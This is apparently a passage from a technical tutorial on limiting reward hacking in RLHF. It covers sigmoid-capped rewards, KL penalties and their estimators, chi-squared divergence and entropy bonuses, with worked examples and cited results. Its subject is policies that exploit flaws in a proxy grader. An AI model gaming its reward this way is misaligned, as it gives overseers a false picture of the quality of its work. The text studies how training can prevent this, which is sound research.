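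A check alone would probably have been too sparse a reward. The team also tried a reward that was 1 if the judge rated the prediction closer to the real output than the initial policy's prediction was, and 0 otherwise. Training converged slowly, partly because this reward carried so little information. Combining a detailed but gameable judge with a crude check that is harder to game is a compromise between sparse rewards and gameable ones. It doesn't prevent every kind of instability. Training also collapsed when the team used several examples from the same recorded session, which shared most of their text. Using one example per session fixed this.

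### Capping the primary reward instead

Designing a second reward requires some idea of what will go wrong. A trainer who can't predict this can instead limit how much a very high score counts. The reasoning is that the reward model learned from ordinary answers, so an extremely high score is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of an exceptionally good answer.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a limit from the way reward models are trained. Under the standard model of human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(r − r′), where r and r′ are their rewards. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The probability of being good is then σ(r − r_ref), and they train on its logarithm:

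u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(u/β), where u is the answer's reward. If β is 1 and u is the log-probability that the answer is good, this factor is proportional to the probability that the answer is good, so the best policy is the starting model conditioned on the answer being good.

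Few people would notice the difference between an answer that would beat the reference 99% of the time and one that would beat it 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw reward with β = 1 multiplies the relative probability of the slightly better answer by 10, whereas the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by 1.01. Below the reference, u keeps falling almost linearly, so training still pushes the policy strongly to improve its bad answers.

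The transform also changes the result of adding two rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness, while another has 45% on the first and 99% on the second. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both answers. The log-sigmoid rewards give the balanced answer a higher total, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and the balanced answer's product (0.81) is about 1.8 times the other's (0.45). An excellent score on one quality therefore can't make up for a poor one on the other. This assumes that the judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given answer.

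Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward, trains on

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward model's score for an answer from the reference model to the same prompt. The result always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the new answer ties with the reference, 0.73 when it leads by 1 point, 0.98 at 4 points and 0.998 at 6. The first point of improvement is therefore worth 0.23, and going from 4 to 6 is worth less than 0.02. Training starts where the curve is steepest, since the policy begins as a copy of the reference model.

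Bounding the reward also steadies PPO's value network, which is trained to predict the reward by minimising squared error. Large and widely varying rewards give large errors, which make the advantages unreliable and lead to oversized policy updates. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward has an absolute value below 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². That formula gives no finite bound when γ is 1, but if the only reward comes at the end of an answer and lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 0.25.

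They also prove that the sigmoid reward gives the least noisy policy gradient among a certain class of alternatives. Suppose a person compares the new answer with the reference and reports a win or a loss. Using the probability of a win instead of the reported result gives the same gradient on average but removes the randomness of the report. The theorem assumes the reward model's probabilities are correct, so it offers no protection if the reward model is wrong about an exploit.

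The main experiments used Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. In ordinary PPO training, hacking began when the proxy reward reached about 6. Capping the reward at 5 reduced hacking, and so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The next table compares several transforms by how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model, after adjusting for length.

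| Reward used in PPO | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Every method produced a good model at some point, but the methods differed in how long the model stayed good. Clipping relative to a running mean may have failed because the limit rises along with the scores. With a second pass through the data, the min–max method deteriorated and Preference As Reward did not. The best checkpoints were chosen on a different test set, so a final score can be higher than the "best" one.

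Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Preference As Reward, doesn't raise peak performance, and that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough. The method gives a trainer a longer period in which to stop safely. That advantage may depend on the algorithm. When they used GRPO, which has no value network, they saw no reward hacking with the unchanged reward, and Preference As Reward was only slightly better late in training.

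The earlier example of four answers shows why a cap only delays hacking. The good answers A and B have a proxy reward of 1.0, and the exploit D has 1.5. With a reference reward of 1.0, the sigmoid turns these into 0.50 and 0.62. D's lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.12, but D still has the highest reward. In GRPO, shrinking the lead makes no difference for a group of seven A's and one D, because dividing by the standard deviation gives D an advantage of +2.47 either way. A hard ceiling at 1.0 would tie all three answers, which removes the incentive to move towards D but gives the policy no reason to avoid it. To rank D below A and B, the trainer would still need to detect and penalise it.

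## The KL penalty: paying the model to stay near its starting point

A KL penalty can rank the exploit D below the good answers A and B even if nobody has noticed the flaw in the grader, because the reference model produces D only once in 200 tries. Each answer loses reward according to how much more likely it has become than under the reference model, so a policy that often gives a formerly rare answer loses a lot of reward. This works well if exploits are rare in the reference model's outputs and good answers are common. But the penalty treats a rare good answer the same way as a rare exploit.

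### From a charge on each token to the best policy

When the model produces token yₜ after the text cₜ (the prompt and everything written so far), the trainer adds this to its reward:

−β log( π(yₜ | cₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | cₜ) )

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the penalty is β log 3, or about 1.1β. If the policy has made the token less likely, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus. These terms apply at every token, while the primary reward R is usually given at the last one. Over a whole answer, they add up to β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Averaged over answers sampled from the policy, this sum is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

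For a single prompt, the trainer therefore maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ R(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

To find the best policy, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J(π) cancels the reference model:

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

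The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

### The four answers, solved

The formula gives exact results for the four answers, whose proxy rewards are 1, 1, 0.4 and 1.5.

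| β | A | B | C | D (exploit) | Proxy reward | True value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 60.6% | 12.1% | 26.3% | 1.0% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 9.0% | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 37.2% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 55.3% | 1.28 | 0.45 | 2.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 1.50 | 0.01 | 5.24 |

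Weakening the penalty helps at first, because A and B replace the mediocre answer C. The true value peaks at about 0.91 when β is near 0.28. At lower β, D's share grows quickly, and the true value falls most between β = 0.2 and β = 0.05. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so a trainer can't detect this decline from the proxy reward alone.

D becomes more likely than A when its lead in reward exceeds β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's starting probability to D's. Here the lead is 0.5 and A started out 100 times as likely as D, so D becomes more likely when β is below 0.5/log 100, or about 0.11. For an exploit with the same lead that started out a million times rarer than A, β would have to be below about 0.036. The penalty's protection therefore grows slowly with the rarity of the exploit, and a larger lead in reward can cancel it.

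A stays five times as likely as B at every β. They have the same reward, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and keeps the ratio they had in the starting model. This is one reason this optimum tends to have a single peak.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because maximising expected reward does not reward variety.

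With the penalty, the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which describes what text is likely before anyone considers its quality. The factor exp(R/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence. The appendix to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* gives a case in which this is literally true, where the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1. The log-sigmoid reward in the previous section uses the same construction.

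On this view, training can go wrong because the target π* is bad or because the model fails to reach it. At β = 0.05 in the table, a model that exactly matched the target would still produce the exploit 99.5% of the time. A trainer could also approximate the same target without reinforcement learning, for instance by sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable answers.

The Bayesian reading helps less with choosing β. Strict Bayesian updating counts the evidence once, which corresponds to β = 1. Halving β squares the factor exp(R/β), which amounts to counting the same evidence twice, and β = 0.05 counts it twenty times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on such settings. They also credit the penalty with keeping the original model's fluency and diversity, but in the four-answer example it does so only while β is large enough.

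### Evidence that it limits hacking

*Correlated Proxies* compared training with and without a KL penalty on several tasks with known exploits. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 |
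| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 |

The penalty prevented a severe failure in every case, but on the last two tasks the policy only performed about as well as it had before training. These results also use the best of several coefficients, chosen by the true reward, which a trainer normally can't measure easily.

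They compare a penalised run with an unpenalised one that has already gone wrong. A trainer could instead stop the unpenalised run early. Gao and colleagues made that comparison in 2022, in their experiments with a "gold" reward model as the judge. They described how the gold score changed during reinforcement learning with a simple curve:

gold score = d (a − b log d)

The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises until d reaches exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. When they varied the penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, with no measurable gain in the gold score. They therefore ran all their other experiments without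 the penalty, though they warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

The same curve, including the decline after the peak, also fits methods that learn directly from preference comparisons, without PPO or a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

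Distance from the starting policy is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimised. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 even for 60,000 answers. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

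In the four-answer example, stopping early can beat every fixed penalty. On its plateau the unpenalised run has a true value close to 1, whereas the best penalised optimum reaches only 0.91. But the trainer has to know when to stop, which requires some measure of true quality during the run. A penalty also needs such a measure for choosing β, but a well-chosen β leaves the policy at a safe resting point if training continues. (Some trainers adjust β during the run to hold the divergence near a target.)

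### What the penalty costs

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from text. One proxy reward was GenEval, which checks whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The next table shows results after 2,000 training steps. HPSv3 is a separate model of human preferences that was not used in training, and the diversity score measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

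| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Selective penalty with resets | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |

Without a penalty, the proxy reward rose while image quality and variety fell. The ordinary penalty prevented this, but for the same amount of training the proxy reward was 13 points lower on a scale of 100. On a second task, which rewarded legible text in images, the gap was smaller: 0.86 with the penalty and 0.92 without it.

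Some of the lost reward would have been real improvement. When He and colleagues trained the model to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten, it succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty, 27% with β = 0.01 and 9% with β = 0.04, compared with 1% for the starting model. The stronger penalty held back an ability that the starting model barely had. This follows from the formula for π*, in which a good output that starts out very rare needs a large reward to become common.

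Their remedy applies the penalty only to suspicious images, about 10% of each batch. To find these, they take the share of the batch that each image beats on the proxy reward and subtract the average share it beats on two other reward models. An image that scores high on the proxy but low on the other two is probably exploiting a flaw in the proxy. In the four-answer example, this would penalise D and leave A and B free to become more likely, provided that the other reward models don't share the grader's flaw.

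They also replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling the policy back to an outdated model. But these resets weaken the protection. If each round reaches its optimum under the ordinary penalty, the second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again, so two rounds give the same result as one round with β halved. Two rounds at β = 0.2 would raise D from 9% to 55%.

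The selective method recovered the whole proxy reward and prevented much of the damage, but its HPSv3 score was still below the starting model's. The full version of *GARDO*, which also favours varied images, scored 9.27 on HPSv3, compared with 10.17 for the ordinary penalty. It scored slightly lower than the ordinary penalty on three other measures of image quality, including scores from the two models used to select which images to penalise. But its images matched their prompts better by one measure and were more varied, with a diversity score of 24.95 against 21.73.

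### When the reward has extreme errors

The penalty limits the gain from an exploit only if extremely high rewards are rare enough under the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the limit fails when the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

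Suppose the probability of a reward above t under the reference model is 1/t³ for large t. Take a policy that matches the reference model, except that one answer in 1,000 has a reward above 10,000. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. Such answers have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference model, so the divergence is about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02. If the policy instead produces one answer in 100,000 with a reward above a million, the average reward rises by at least about as much and the divergence falls to 0.0003. The other answers are unchanged, so the true value hardly improves. With this reward distribution, Z is infinite and the formula for π* gives no optimum at any β.

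With a light tail, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, the first of these policies has a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is itself light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

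They tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 answers generated by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse exploits.

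A proxy with light tails can still be unsafe. A bounded reward, such as the sigmoid reward in the previous section, cannot have a heavy tail. The four answers have bounded rewards, yet a weak penalty leads to the exploit because the answer with the largest error is also the worst one. Kwa and colleagues think a similar link between error and true value explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues' theorem is about which policies exist, and ordinary training may not find the low-divergence ones.

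### When the reference model is too narrow

The penalty also relies on the reference model giving sensible probabilities wherever the policy might go. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that this can fail badly in simulated robot control. Their reference policies were neural networks trained to imitate a few expert demonstrations. For each state, such a network predicts a normal distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The predicted variance collapsed towards zero in states unlike those in the demonstrations, so the network's predictions were most confident in the states its training data didn't cover.

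The KL divergence between two normal distributions contains the term (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²), where μ is the policy's mean action and μ₀ and σ₀² are the reference policy's mean and variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 when σ₀² is 0.01 and 125 when it is 0.001. The gradient contains a similar term, (a − μ₀)/σ₀² for an action a, which also grows without limit as σ₀² shrinks. The penalty then outweighs the task reward and pulls the policy towards actions that the reference policy had no good basis for choosing.

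To confirm this, Rudner and colleagues kept the reference policy's mean actions fixed and changed only its variance. With smaller variances, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the policy learned badly or not at all. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the reference policy needs to be less certain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. Rudner and colleagues therefore replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from its data. In a door-opening task with the same mean actions, policies trained with the networks' variances succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

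A language model chooses among a fixed set of tokens, so its penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/π_ref, and the explosion should be much milder. A narrow reference model is still a problem, because the policy can't easily learn good answers that the reference model gives almost no probability. If the starting probability of B were one in a million, B would stay 500,000 times less likely than A at every β, even though both have the same reward.

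### A divergence with a guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare outputs much more heavily:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. Moving all the probability to D gives a χ² of 199, compared with 1 for moving it all to A. The heavy-tailed example with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a χ² of about a million.

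The paper proves a lower bound on how much the policy improves over the starting policy:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, which must be positive, and the σ's are the standard deviations of the two rewards on those outputs. If the right-hand side is above zero, the trained policy has a higher true reward than the starting policy. Maximising the right-hand side means training on the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²). The penalty can be weaker when the proxy tracks the true reward better at the start.

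In the four-answer example, r is about 0.94 and λ is about 0.10. The best policy under this penalty gives A and B together 97% of the probability, still in a ratio of five to one, and D about 3%. The theorem guarantees a true value of at least 0.93, and the actual value is 0.97, higher than the KL penalty achieves at any β. But calculating λ requires r, which can't be measured without some access to the true reward. The bound can also be negative, which makes it uninformative.

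For agents that act over many steps, the paper applies the divergence to the states (situations) the agent reaches as well as to its actions. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the starting policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in both states and actions with χ² gave a true reward of −47,600, against −73,400 for the ordinary KL penalty. The method requires training another network to estimate the divergence. For a language model that gives a single answer, including states makes no difference, and χ² scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

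### Common code follows a different gradient

Trainers estimate the KL divergence, like the expected reward, from the answers they sample. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied the two usual estimators. For each token, with ρ = π_ref/π,

K1 = −log ρ  and  K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both average 0.14 under the policy, which is the true KL divergence, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

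A correct estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the penalty on each answer and the probability of sampling that answer, and both affect the average penalty. Code that adds the estimate to the reward accounts only for the change in probability, while code that differentiates it in the training objective accounts only for the change in the penalty on each answer. For K1, the change in the penalty on each answer averages to zero, so placing K1 in the reward gives exactly the right gradient. Placing it in the objective adds noise but no penalty on average.

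GRPO places K3 in the objective, where its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, D(π_ref ‖ π), calculated token by token. This divergence is large when the policy abandons tokens that the reference model would use, but it puts little weight on a token that the reference model rarely uses. For the four answers, treated as single tokens, the two directions give similar results at β = 1. At β = 0.2, the reversed penalty lets answer D have about 69% of the probability, compared with 9% under the intended penalty. The same coefficient can therefore give much less protection against a rare exploit.

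Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination, using coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Intended | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the objective | Zero | Unstable at several coefficients |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
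| K3 in the objective | Reversed divergence | Stable, with lower scores |

At β = 0.05, placing K1 in the reward gave Qwen average relative gains over GRPO's arrangement of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. The rewards came from checking answers against a known solution, so these experiments measure stability and accuracy but do not test protection against a gameable reward.

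### Why some recipes leave it out

Some recent methods for training models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, *DAPO* argues against the penalty because it restricts exploration and requires keeping a second model in memory. They also note that Prime-RL, an open-source training library, seems to have removed its KL term. Vassoyan and colleagues (2025) proposed a compromise that ignores the penalty only on critical tokens, where exploration matters most.

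Their results partly support this. Raising β consistently lowered scores in the mathematics runs, and a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to predict the inputs and outputs of code did best with no penalty. When a program can check answers reliably, there may be little for the policy to exploit, but the penalty still slows its progress. That argument is much weaker when the reward comes from a learned model or a checker with known gaps.

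Training on stale outputs is another exception. On a number puzzle, with data from policies 5, 10 or 20 updates old, Shah and colleagues found that runs without a penalty became unstable. Adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the objective, with β = 0.005, stabilised them. Huang and colleagues' run, described earlier, collapsed despite a KL penalty, but its coefficient was five times smaller and the model and task were different. Shah and colleagues also note from earlier work that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap between penalised and unpenalised runs. A trainer who needs the penalty for stability may therefore not have to keep the model close to its starting point.

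## The entropy bonus: paying the model to stay uncertain

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over many options, whatever they are, whereas a KL penalty penalises it for moving away from the reference model. The bonus is meant to keep the policy exploring, because if the policy always gives the same answer, training cannot reveal whether another would score higher. People training language models usually compute entropy separately for each token, over the whole vocabulary. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averages this entropy over the tokens of an answer, multiplies it by a coefficient λ and adds the result to the GRPO objective.

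### A KL penalty with a uniform reference

If a reference model gives each of V options a probability of 1/V, then

D(π ‖ uniform) = log V − H(π)

Since log V is a constant, rewarding entropy is the same as penalising divergence from a uniform reference model. The best policy therefore has the same form as before but without the reference model's probabilities, so π*(y) is proportional to exp(R(y)/λ).

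For the four answers in the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.2 gives A and B 7% each and the exploit D 86%. A started out five times as likely as B, so the bonus has removed the starting model's preference between equally good answers. It has also removed the protection against D, which had only 9% under a KL penalty of the same strength. With the entropy bonus, the true value at the optimum is below 0.6 for every λ, compared with 0.758 before training.

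On average, the reward and the bonus together change the adjustable number behind a token's probability in proportion to

π(v) [ A(v) + λ( −log π(v) − H ) ]

where π(v) is the token's probability and A(v) is its advantage. The quantity −log π(v) is the token's surprise, and H is the average surprise. The bonus therefore raises tokens that are more surprising than average and lowers the others. With two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1, the surprises are 0.11 and 2.30 and the average is 0.33, so the bonus moves probability from the first to the second unless the reward pushes harder the other way.

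### Why training on a reward lowers entropy

Some loss of entropy is part of learning, since a policy that has found better answers should give them more often. In entropy collapse, entropy falls to near zero, often early in training, and the policy hardly explores afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with plain GRPO, most of the fall came within the first 100 steps.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, traced the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers that of the alternatives. Most sampled tokens are already likely, so this usually concentrates the distribution further. A negative advantage usually spreads the distribution out, because the update moves probability from a likely token to the others.

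To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems while ignoring either the tokens with negative advantages or those with positive advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015 when the negative tokens were ignored, close to the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO, and at 0.88 when the positive tokens were ignored. A positive advantage on a rare token can still raise entropy, so the sign of the advantage is only part of the explanation. Entropy falls fastest when the tokens with high advantages are also the likely ones. Reusing data also speeds up the fall. Entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch and at 0.018 with four.

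### A long tail of bad tokens

In a game with four possible moves, a bonus for randomness makes an agent try the other three. A language model has far more options at each step, and almost all of them are nonsense. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary had a probability above one in a million.

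The paper points out that the entropy gradient contains the factor 1 + log π(v), which is largest in magnitude for the least likely tokens. This factor applies to the gradient with respect to probabilities. The actual update also multiplies it by π(v), as in the formula above, so a very unlikely token gains probability slowly. But the reward's effect on that token is also multiplied by π(v), so the token still gains probability if the bonus outweighs the reward.

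Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and the policy is almost certain of the right one. Each wrong token has an advantage of about −1, and the entropy H is close to zero. The bonus then outweighs the lost reward for any wrong token whose probability is below e^(−1/λ). With λ = 0.05, this limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹, and all the wrong tokens together end up with only 0.03% of the probability, which is harmless. Doubling the coefficient λ to 0.1 raises the limit to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is tiny for one token but adds up to more than 1 over the whole vocabulary. At the new optimum, the wrong tokens have 87% of the probability, so the model produces mostly nonsense.

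In practice, one token in a long answer usually has a much smaller effect on the reward, so the bonus can cause trouble at lower coefficients. Hu and colleagues show a run with a coefficient of 0.05 in which the policy degraded towards a uniform distribution. This runaway rise in entropy is called entropy explosion. It does more damage in long answers because every later step of a derivation builds on a stray token.

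### One coefficient, opposite results

*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mistral trained its first reasoning models. Mistral tried an entropy bonus on a 3-billion-parameter model. With the same coefficient, entropy still fell when the training data contained only mathematics problems, but rose sharply when it also included programming problems, so Mistral dropped the bonus.

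Zhang and colleagues found that the right coefficient for the entropy bonus also depends on how hard the problems are. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on easy school problems and, separately, on competition problems. Moderate increases in the coefficient improved accuracy on the competition problems but reduced it on the easy ones. At 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and the answers became much longer. They also cite Cui and colleagues (2025), who found that small coefficients did not prevent entropy collapse.

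### Letting the coefficient adapt

A trainer can set a target entropy and adjust the bonus coefficient during training to keep entropy near it. An earlier rule, from a 2025 technical report on the Skywork reasoning models, turns the bonus on when entropy falls below a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues object that starting entropy varies widely with the model, the data and the sampling temperature, so the same threshold can be strict in one run and loose in another. They set the target to a fraction of the starting entropy, 40% by default. After each step, the bonus's overall strength, α, rises by a fixed amount if entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount if it is above, but never goes below zero.

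They then divide the bonus among the questions according to difficulty:

λ(q) = α × max(0, ρ − g(q)) / ρ

Here g(q) is the share of the group's answers to question q that are correct, and ρ is a cut-off set to 0.2 by default. A question the model always gets wrong receives the full bonus, a question it gets right 10% of the time receives half, and a question it gets right 20% of the time or more receives none.

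The next table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, in per cent.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO | 46.0 | 66.0 |
| GRPO with the adaptive bonus | 55.4 | 76.0 |

GRPO alone made single answers more accurate (pass@1) but did not increase the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 (pass@32). The adaptive bonus improved both. A tuned fixed coefficient reached only about 48.8% on pass@1, so most of the gain came from the adaptation. Another method, which restrains updates on tokens with both high probability and high advantage, did almost as well, with 55.0% on pass@1 and 75.2% on pass@32.

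Setting ρ to zero gave a slightly higher pass@1 of 55.8%. The bonus then applies only to questions with no correct answer in the group. Such a group has no reward gradient for the bonus to interfere with. The bonus can make the next attempts more varied, but it can't favour the better ones.

### Training on the model's own majority answer

The difficulty of choosing a coefficient is easiest to analyse in self-consistency training, where the trainer has no reference answers. Instead, the model answers each question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. This reinforces whichever answer happens to lead, and if that answer is wrong, the correct one can disappear from the samples.

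Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, modelled training on a single question. In one case, the question has ten possible answers, one of which is the most likely while the other nine are equally likely. The model gives 16 answers at a time, and the trainer does not divide the advantages by their standard deviation.

Suppose the leading answer has slightly more than 10% of the probability. It wins the vote a little more often than the others, so the reward increases its share while the entropy bonus reduces it. Near an even split, the bonus is stronger if its coefficient λ is above 0.363. As the lead grows, the effect of the reward at first increases faster than that of the bonus, so a larger λ is needed to reverse the growth. The required λ peaks at 0.546, when the leading answer has 26.5%. Beyond that, the leader already wins the vote most of the time, so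 the effect of the reward increases more slowly than that of the bonus.

This gives three regimes:

| Coefficient | Where training ends |
|---|---|
| Below 0.363 | One answer leads, however small its initial lead |
| 0.363 to 0.546 | A small lead disappears, while a large one survives |
| Above 0.546 | All ten answers are equally likely |

A bonus below the window can't stop an unsure model from committing to whichever answer was slightly ahead, and one above it erases even a strong, possibly justified preference. Only a bonus inside the window can preserve the model's existing confidence without making it confident where it was unsure. Even then, the unsure model ends up with an even split, which is useless as a final answer.

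The window also moves with the number of plausible answers. Hwang and Hwang calculated it for a related reward, the probability that another sample gives the same answer. The window runs from 0.25 to 0.311 with four plausible answers, and from about 0.063 to 0.193 with sixteen. A coefficient of 0.2 is therefore too weak to prevent collapse on a question with four plausible answers, but strong enough to flatten the distribution completely on one with sixteen. The opposite results in *Magistral* may have a similar cause, although those rewards came from checking answers.

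They also proved that, in this model, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes the order of their probabilities. It can keep a correct answer among the samples, but it can't make that answer more probable than a wrong majority answer. Raising the sampling temperature, another common remedy, changes only how fast the policy collapses.

The theory treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Hwang and Hwang's language-model experiments tested other terms rather than the entropy bonus. One was a bonus for rare answers, computed on whole answers. It raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct from 56% to 71%, but lowered the accuracy of single answers from 48% to 37%.

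### Loosening the upper clipping limit

Many recent recipes leave out the entropy bonus and change the update rule instead. PPO and GRPO limit how far one batch can move the policy. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1 + ε times what it was when the model generated the batch, where ε is usually 0.2. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach this limit, which would be 1.08, but a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens, including good ones.

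*DAPO* raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. A token whose probability rises by the maximum allowed in every batch becomes a hundred times as likely after about 26 batches with the old limit, and after about 19 with the new one. The higher limit lets positive advantages increase entropy by strengthening rare tokens, instead of mostly strengthening common ones.

Rastogi and colleagues found that this worked better than the bonus on both datasets. It maintained entropy on the dataset of mathematics alone and let entropy fall on the one that combined mathematics and programming. They still had to adjust ε between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable.

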